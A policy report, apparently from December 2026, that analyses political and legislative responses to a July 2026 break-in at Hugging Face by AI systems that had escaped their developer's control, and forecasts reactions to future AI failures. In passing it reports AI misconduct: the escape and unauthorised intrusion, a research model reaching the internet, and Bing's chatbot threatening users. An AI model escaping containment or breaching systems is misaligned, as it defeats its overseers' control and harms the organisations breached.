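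The argument about China is strongest against a pause in development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A duty to report accidents within 15 days would slow a large company much less than a pause would. China also has its own AI rules, including security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, though these largely control what the chatbots say.

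Some Republicans disagreed with their leaders. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design the rules first. Congress could then write some of them into law. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI. Not all Democrats were alarmed. A senior House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them.

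The White House preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies to a law. On 29 September, Trump and Johnson met AI executives privately, and the executives signed a statement that companies are responsible for developing their technology safely, with "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the statement "morally binding", but it is not a safety rule because nobody can enforce it.

### The November elections

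Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). But Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

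Both can be true, because many people will call a subject important when a pollster names it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which voters had strong local reasons to dislike. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, and Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. The results are therefore poor evidence that voters were reacting to what happened at Hugging Face.

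The AI industry's political spending also began before the incident. In early July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described groups spending heavily to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. The largest, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

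*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future's affiliates put $4.8 million into a Senate race in South Carolina, where the Republican they backed lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and finds that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

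That does not prove voters punished candidates for taking the money, because most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in a year when Republicans lost generally. Public First also spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

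### What the new Congress can do

Democrats planned many bills on AI and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). AI also became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both men for a "day-one plan". In his letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he proposed outside evaluation of AI models, a select committee, and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He cited jobs, energy bills, water and experts' warnings but did not mention the July incident.

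Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that he cited recent cyber disruptions and concerns about AI hacking. Schumer had led the Senate's work on AI in 2023. Much of that work took place in closed meetings, which Hickok and Rotenberg consider a serious mistake.

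Overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate, so control of Congress alone is not enough to pass a law the president opposes. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and at least eleven to override a veto if all 100 senators voted. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to write lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

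### The states

California acted before Congress did. Governor Gavin Newsom announced on 9 September that he had signed two bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits the bill covers.

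The announcement came the day after Coxon resigned and seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. California's legislature finishes its session at the end of August in election years, so a September signature is normal. The incident may have made a veto less likely, but it did not lead the state to adopt shutdown powers, which neither law contains. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that required a kill switch.

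States also had safety rules before July. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and in December 2025 New York's governor signed the law that Bores had co-written. The FRONTIER Act would limit state rules of this kind.

### Europe, Britain and South Korea

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. It delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to begin on 2 August. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. European institutions had been negotiating the change for months, so it was not a response to the Hugging Face incident.

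The delay covers uses such as screening job applicants, which had little to do with the failure in July. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. For the most capable models, these include assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Europe therefore already had the kind of binding rules for frontier models that Congress was still discussing.

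The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban followed a public outcry in January 2026 over images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began to apply on 2 December. Legislators could act within months because they were already amending the Act. The public could also picture the victims more easily than the owners of some datasets and passwords at Hugging Face.

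Britain relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation and can't block a release. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. Both arrangements predate the incident.

### What OpenAI changed

When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it said it was strengthening the protections around its training and tests. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August that it would pause some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

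By November, OpenAI had stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its strongest models now continually test the barriers meant to contain them, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Staff must write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before employees may use it and again before release.

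These measures address the July failure more directly than any of the bills in Congress. But they are OpenAI's own rules, and the company can relax them whenever it likes. The September episode also shows that the first round of changes had not fully stopped models from reaching the internet.

On 9 September, OpenAI also urged congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for compulsory national requirements. He also supported some state laws and global standards, even if those slowed progress. Critics could fairly point to OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's donations to a group that wants light regulation, although that group also favours a national standard.

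Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in an essay to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed, but this did not commit any of them to a particular pace.

### Which steps responded to the incident

| Step | Began before 21 July? | Link to the incident | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
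| Export controls on Anthropic | Yes | None | Lifted |
| Voluntary federal review | Yes, with the June order | The order came first | Introduced, terms secret |
| Kill switch bill | Yes, draft of 13 July | Sponsors cited it | In a House committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, in 2025 | Sponsors cited AI hacking | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, June draft | The draft came first | Not passed, revision promised |
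| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | In part | Staff warnings were the main motive | Not passed |
| Hawley's liability plan | No | A response to AI hacking | Not passed |
| White House commitment | No | Followed the incident and the warnings | Signed, not enforceable |
| California's two laws | Yes, in 2025 | The bills came first | Enacted |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Yes | None | In force |
| OpenAI's new procedures | No | Aimed at similar failures | In use at the company |

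California's law is the only new one in the table that adds safety rules, and its sponsors wrote it before the incident. Everything that clearly began afterwards is either a proposal or a voluntary measure.

It is too early to say whether the incident will produce a federal law. Of the nine legal responses to earlier accidents, only the American drug law after thalidomide passed within four and a half months. But the current bills have only weeks left, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

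### Kingdon's and Birkland's predictions

Kingdon's theory fits these months well. Lieu attached a finished draft to a new problem within two days, as Kingdon expects policy entrepreneurs to do. Congress had several workable proposals and a widely reported AI failure to respond to, but the president and the speaker did not want a law. On 21 July, Kingdon's theory could already have been used to predict the deadlock, since Trump had issued an order in December 2025 restricting state regulation of AI. In California, the governor and legislature were willing to act, and the bills passed. Control of Congress has since changed with the elections, but Trump can still veto its bills, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration.

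Birkland's prediction that official attention will rise quickly fits these events less well. Safety groups praised the kill switch bill at once, but Hawley did not announce his investigation until seven weeks after the disclosure, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action only after Coxon resigned. OpenAI knew about the incident before others did, which made it a weaker focusing event and may help explain the delay.

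The summer recess does not seem to explain why most members of Congress did not react to the Hugging Face incident in August. On 11 September, three days before Congress returned, Solender reported the wave of demands for action that followed the staff warnings. Members could have reacted to the incident from outside Washington in the same way.

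## What to expect after the next serious AI failure

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved AI systems that had escaped their developer's control, and nobody was hurt. People who work on AI safety had argued for years about such events, which they call "warning shots". The break-in seems to have had little direct effect on public opinion, and Congress passed no AI safety law in the months that followed. A worse failure might have a very different effect, and the earlier debate gives some idea of the circumstances in which it would.

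### The argument over warning shots

People who expect an AI accident to increase support for safety rules often cite Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody, yet supporters of new reactors lost almost all of their lead over opponents, and the regulator rewrote many of its rules. Americans were ready to be frightened. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier, and the plant's spokesmen gave reassurances that they soon had to take back. Conditions for AI look similar, since films about runaway machines are common and few people trust the companies. In 2026, 27% of Americans told Gallup that they had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

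But Three Mile Island is unusual. Opinion in Tokyo showed no lasting change after the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa leak, and fear of self-driving cars did not rise after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The July break-in at Hugging Face also had little effect. It was over before the public heard of it, whereas the danger at Three Mile Island lasted for days and the regulator could act without asking Congress.

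Sceptics reply that people may not interpret an accident as a "warning shot". If nothing terrible happened, one person can conclude that the danger is real and another that the safeguards worked. Even deaths may not settle the question. If an AI system running intensive-care equipment killed patients in a dozen hospitals, one hospital might suspect a power cut and another a software update, while their lawyers favoured explanations that reduced the hospitals' liability. By the time investigators identified the AI system as the cause, many people might have made up their minds or stopped following the story. Smaller failures may also make people complacent. Many people were amused when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023.

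The first part of this reply has good support. After Three Mile Island, people tended to interpret the accident in ways that fit their existing views, and a year after the Gulf oil spill, most Americans called it an unusual accident. The American press largely ignored thalidomide for months, until Kefauver's staff gave a reporter a story with a heroine. The claim that people get used to failures has weaker support. It fits self-driving cars, but the share of Americans who named AI as a top-five priority tripled during 2026, a year full of alarming AI news.

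A third view is that leaders don't need an accident to support safety rules if they believe that AI puts them personally in danger. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because a spill was not going to kill them, but a runaway AI system might. Supporters of this view compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one.

Fear of nuclear weapons led governments to build more of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests only in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Leaders who fear AI may likewise decide to build more powerful AI before China does. Still, politicians have acted on AI without an accident. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and in September 2026 dozens of members of Congress demanded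 action after a researcher resigned. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called the September 2026 warnings a hoax, so action without an accident depends heavily on who is in office.

### The November 2026 outages

A run of technical failures in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused a failure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems on 17 November.

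The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also thought the outages were probably unconnected.

AI did contribute indirectly to at least one of these outages. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after being patched. People could reasonably disagree about whether AI caused the NSA's outage or humans botched the repair of a real flaw that AI had found.

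The official denials did not persuade most voters. In a survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, 46% thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were unsure (Rasmussen Reports, *Tech Troubles*). YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks, including 27% who were very worried. Neither result measures how many people blamed AI. People who suspect foreign hackers will probably want stronger defences or retaliation more than compulsory tests of AI models.

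A simple formula gives an idea of how much this matters:

rise in support = *U* × *H* × *B* × *C*

An accident raises support for stricter AI rules when people who do not yet favour them hear of it, blame AI and change their minds. In Navigator's October poll 66% wanted more regulation, which leaves 34% who did not. Suppose that 90% of that group hear of an accident and a quarter of those who blame AI change their minds. If 80% of those who hear of it blame AI, support rises by 34 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 6.1 points. If only 30% do, it rises by 2.3 points, which an ordinary poll could not distinguish from chance.

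Researchers could already check part of this with data from The Economist/YouGov (2026), which asked the same 1,623 people whether the outages were related and whether the government should regulate AI more. They could see whether people who suspected a link were more likely to want more regulation, though those people may have been more likely to want it even before the outages.

### Four kinds of event

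The ranges and probabilities below are this report's own judgements, made on 5 December 2026. They apply to the United States and to events before the end of 2027, while Trump is president and, from January 2027, Democrats control Congress. They are estimates of what would follow each event, not of how likely the event is.

- **A breach without injuries.** An AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, the developer admits it within two weeks, and nobody is hurt.
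- **A disputed outage.** Payments, electricity or another essential service fails across several states for at least three days, and a month later experts or officials still disagree about whether AI caused it.
- **Traced deaths.** An AI system's error kills at least ten people, and the company or an official investigator confirms the cause within a month.
- **Deliberate mass killing.** An attacker kills at least 100 people, and federal officials say that AI gave essential help.

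The next table shows changes in percentage points from the last comparable poll before the event. Support is the share who want more regulation of AI (66% in Navigator's October poll), salience is the share who name AI among their top five priorities (21%), and the partisan gap is Democratic minus Republican support for more regulation (13 points). The true change should have an 80% chance of falling inside each range, with a 10% chance of falling below it and a 10% chance of falling above it.

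| Event | Support: one month | Support: one year | Salience: one month | Salience: one year | Gap: one month | Gap: one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach without injuries | −1 to +4 | −3 to +4 | −2 to +6 | −6 to +6 | −3 to +5 | −4 to +7 |
| Disputed outage | −1 to +6 | −3 to +5 | 0 to +10 | −6 to +6 | −3 to +8 | −4 to +8 |
| Traced deaths | +2 to +11 | 0 to +8 | +4 to +18 | −3 to +10 | −6 to +6 | −5 to +9 |
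| Deliberate mass killing | +4 to +15 | +1 to +12 | +12 to +40 | +2 to +20 | −8 to +6 | −5 to +12 |

To test these ranges, a pollster should repeat the same question three to six weeks after the event and again after eleven to thirteen months. One poll of 1,000 people is not enough, because chance alone can move the partisan gap by 10 points. Pooling three polls before the event and three after it would reduce that movement to about 6 points and cut the margin of error for support from about 4 points to 2.5.

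The legal forecasts have stricter tests. *Executive action* means that within 90 days the president or a federal agency orders at least one AI developer to test, report on, restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary promise does not count. *A federal statute* means a law enacted within twelve months that either puts a new safety requirement on developers based on their models' general capabilities or makes developers liable for accidents. *A state law* must impose a safety rule on AI developers within twelve months, and legislators must have introduced or rewritten the bill after the event and cited the event.

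| Event | Executive action | Federal statute | State law | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 15% | 8% | – | Moderate |
| Breach without injuries | 20% | 10% | 25% | Moderate |
| Disputed outage | 20% | 9% | 20% | Low |
| Traced deaths | 45% | 20% | 55% | Low to moderate |
| Deliberate mass killing | 75% | 45% | 75% | Low |

The row without an event is a baseline. In the eleven months to early December, the government issued one clear order of the required kind, the June export controls on Anthropic. If such orders came at random at that rate, the chance of one in any 90 days would be about 24%. The table gives a lower figure, 15%, because the administration has since preferred voluntary arrangements. The row has no figure for state law because that test requires an event, but some state will very likely pass an AI safety law in 2027 even without one.

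### Why the forecasts differ

The July incident is the main evidence for how people would react to another breach. Most people in the August focus groups had not heard of it, and the polls that could have detected an immediate effect showed little. A second breach might alarm people more, because it would suggest that the first repairs had failed, or less, because they had heard similar news before. These possibilities roughly cancel out. The forecast would be too low if the breach went on for days in public, as Three Mile Island did, or if it exposed millions of people's bank accounts or medical records.

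A long outage would affect almost everyone, so it could raise salience quickly, but it is less clear what people would want done about it. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 produced no federal law even though its cause was clear within hours. Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks* reports that Democrats asked for a congressional briefing after the November failures. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) describes how officials, meanwhile, kept insisting that there had been no cyberattack. A dispute like that gives each party a reason to doubt the other, particularly if the government runs the service that failed, so the range for the partisan gap extends higher than it does after a breach.

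More outages are likely, whatever their cause. Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity researcher in London, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that he expected more such incidents as AI use spreads, partly because much of today's infrastructure was not designed for it. If several outages happened in a row and investigators traced a later one to AI, people might blame AI for the earlier ones too.

Historical evidence is most useful for predicting the response to deaths traced to an AI system, though that evidence is mixed. After the 2018 Uber and Tesla deaths, fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 points in AAA's polls and was still 8 points above its earlier level in early 2019, but Reuters/Ipsos polls showed little lasting change. The Gulf oil spill, which stayed in the news for months, changed opinion on drilling much more. Ten deaths in one hospital over one night would probably produce a change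 near the bottom of the range, while a fault that kept killing people as the company denied it would produce one near the top. Support for rules has less room to rise than support for drilling had to fall, since two thirds of Americans already want more regulation.

Nobody has yet killed a hundred people with essential help from AI, so the last row is based on attacks of other kinds. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. After letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, Congress took until June 2002 to pass a law that tightened control of laboratories holding dangerous germs. Voters already worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. Trump could also support a response to terrorism without admitting that he was wrong about AI taking over. The parties would probably agree at first and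 might later divide over surveillance, or over who had ignored the warnings.

The state figures depend partly on federal policy. A December 2025 executive order uses federal funding and enforcement against state AI laws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. Newsom still signed two bills in September, but the order may discourage smaller states that depend more on federal money. Mass shootings are another reason for caution, since they led states to consider more gun bills but did not clearly increase the number of laws that tightened gun control.

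### Working out one probability

The 20% chance of a federal statute after traced deaths comes from two calculations. The first uses the nine American failures whose legal consequences are listed in the historical table. Congress passed a major safety law within twelve months of two of the nine (22%), the elixir sulfanilamide poisonings and thalidomide.

Adjustments are easier to make with odds. Two successes and seven failures give odds of 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. Each adjustment multiplies the odds. Dividing the final odds by one plus the final odds converts them back into a probability.

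| Step | Multiply odds by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, 2 of 9 | – | 0.29 | 22% |
| Well-known accidents are often well known because a law followed | 0.5 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Congress already has several drafted bills | 2 | 0.29 | 22% |
| The president can veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate | 0.5 | 0.14 | 13% |
| The new majority wants AI laws and has a full two-year Congress ahead | 1.5 | 0.21 | 18% |

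Some evidence supports the adjustment for drafted bills. Four of the nine failures happened when Congress had stalled bills on the subject, and two of those four led to a law within a year, while none of the other five did. With so few cases, doubling the odds seems to be about the largest adjustment the evidence can justify. The other multipliers are rougher guesses. Without the penalty for well-known accidents, the estimate would be 30%, and if the president's opposition divided the odds by four instead of two, it would be 10%.

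The second calculation uses a published forecast. In the spring of 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, held a two-day workshop for forecasters and AI experts. Participants gave a 10% chance that the United States would restrict the computing power used in training by 2025, and 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. In their forecast, a catastrophe therefore multiplied the odds of restrictions by 3.9 (0.43 ÷ 0.11). Applying that multiplier to the odds of a statute without an event, which has an 8% chance, gives a 25% chance after one.

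This forecast is weak evidence. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and to count as a catastrophe, an event had to be little more than a disaster that a senior official of one of five major powers publicly expressed concern about. The participants also gave only a 15% chance to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and Biden ordered it within months of the forecast. The 20% estimate therefore stays closer to the first calculation.

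### What forecasters and markets expect

There seems to be no liquid prediction market on what would follow an AI accident, so the published numbers mainly help to check the row for no accident. In the summer, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance for 2026 at 21%. A question with the same title on Manifold, where people bet with play money, stood at 26% in May. Both questions also count executive orders, which a president can issue alone, so the chance of a statute could be much lower.

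Other forecasts are more pessimistic. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Congress would pass substantive AI regulation before 1 January 2026. Forecasters' final estimate was 1%, and Congress passed none. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that an expert panel had limited hopes for most of the eleven kinds of policy it considered, and grew more sceptical as the exercise went on. The report concludes that comprehensive federal action is unlikely soon and that progress may depend on states and voluntary measures. An estimate of 8% for the coming year is higher than these sources suggest, mainly because the elections have changed who controls Congress.

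### Weak laws, misdirected laws and backlash

A statute could pass the test above and still do little. Suppose traced deaths occurred in 100 cases and a federal statute followed in 20. In perhaps 10 of those 20, the law would only make companies publish documents, with no outside testing and no power to stop a model. In another 5, its main duties would not have applied to the system that failed. That leaves about a 5% chance, after traced deaths, that Congress passes an enforceable law that covers the failure. Confidence in this split is low, but there are precedents for legislation that misses the failure behind it. The central requirement of the 1962 drug law would not have stopped thalidomide, and the kill switch bill excludes accidents during testing even though its sponsors cited one.

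Some of the pressure would probably go towards problems that are easier to picture. In October 2025, traders in a very small Manifold market, *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, gave limits on deepfakes a 43% chance of passing by January 2027, and limits on the largest models 13%. After an AI-assisted attack, Congress might pass surveillance powers or laboratory controls and put no new duties on AI developers. The chance of some federal law in response to such an attack within a year is about 75%, compared with 45% for one that puts duties on developers. A law that doesn't cover AI is not always misdirected, because laboratory controls could be the right response to a biological attack.

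Supporters of a federal safety law may have to accept weaker state laws to get it passed. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written before the midterms, argues that Republicans who want to override state AI laws will have to offer Democratic senators a substantive federal policy in return, and that the most likely result is still no deal. From January, it will be Democrats who need Republican votes and the president's signature. If a federal safety statute passes in 2027, there is a 60% chance that it overrides some state safety rules. That could leave Californians with less protection than before the accident, even if people in most other states gained some.

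Public opinion could also turn against rules. The most likely cause is a false alarm, in which politicians blame AI for an outage and investigators then find an ordinary software fault. Companies would cite the mistake for years. The ranges above include a more than 10% chance that support will be lower a year after a disputed outage than it was before.

### Signs that a window is opening or closing

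Within a week, the press can report momentum for AI safety legislation and then its loss. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the reporters that an AI bill certainly could not pass before the elections and probably could not pass in the weeks after them. He planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop.

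News that a government is considering a rule is also weak evidence that it will act. In May, one participant in the Manifold market switched sides after reports that the White House was studying an order to make companies prove new models safe before release. But the order Trump signed in June made compliance voluntary. Steps that require a politician to give something up are stronger evidence.

| What to watch | The window is opening | The window is closing |
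|---|---|---|
| Cause | An official investigator blames the AI system within a month | The company and the government still disagree after a month |
| Bills | Sponsors publish a text that covers the failure, and a committee votes on it | Members hold hearings and send letters |
| Republicans | The White House names terms it would accept | Trump threatens a veto |
| Blame | Leaders of both parties blame the company | They blame each other's presidents |
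| News | An inquiry, a trial or a second failure keeps the story going | The company withdraws the system and says the problem is fixed |
| Salience | AI is still above its level before the event after three months | AI is back at its old level within three months |

Passing a federal law depends most on the White House's position, and agreement between Republican and Democratic voters depends most on who gets the blame. An early test will come even without another accident, because the kill switch bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress unless it passes in the next few weeks. Whether the new text covers failures during testing will indicate how closely they have studied what happened in July.
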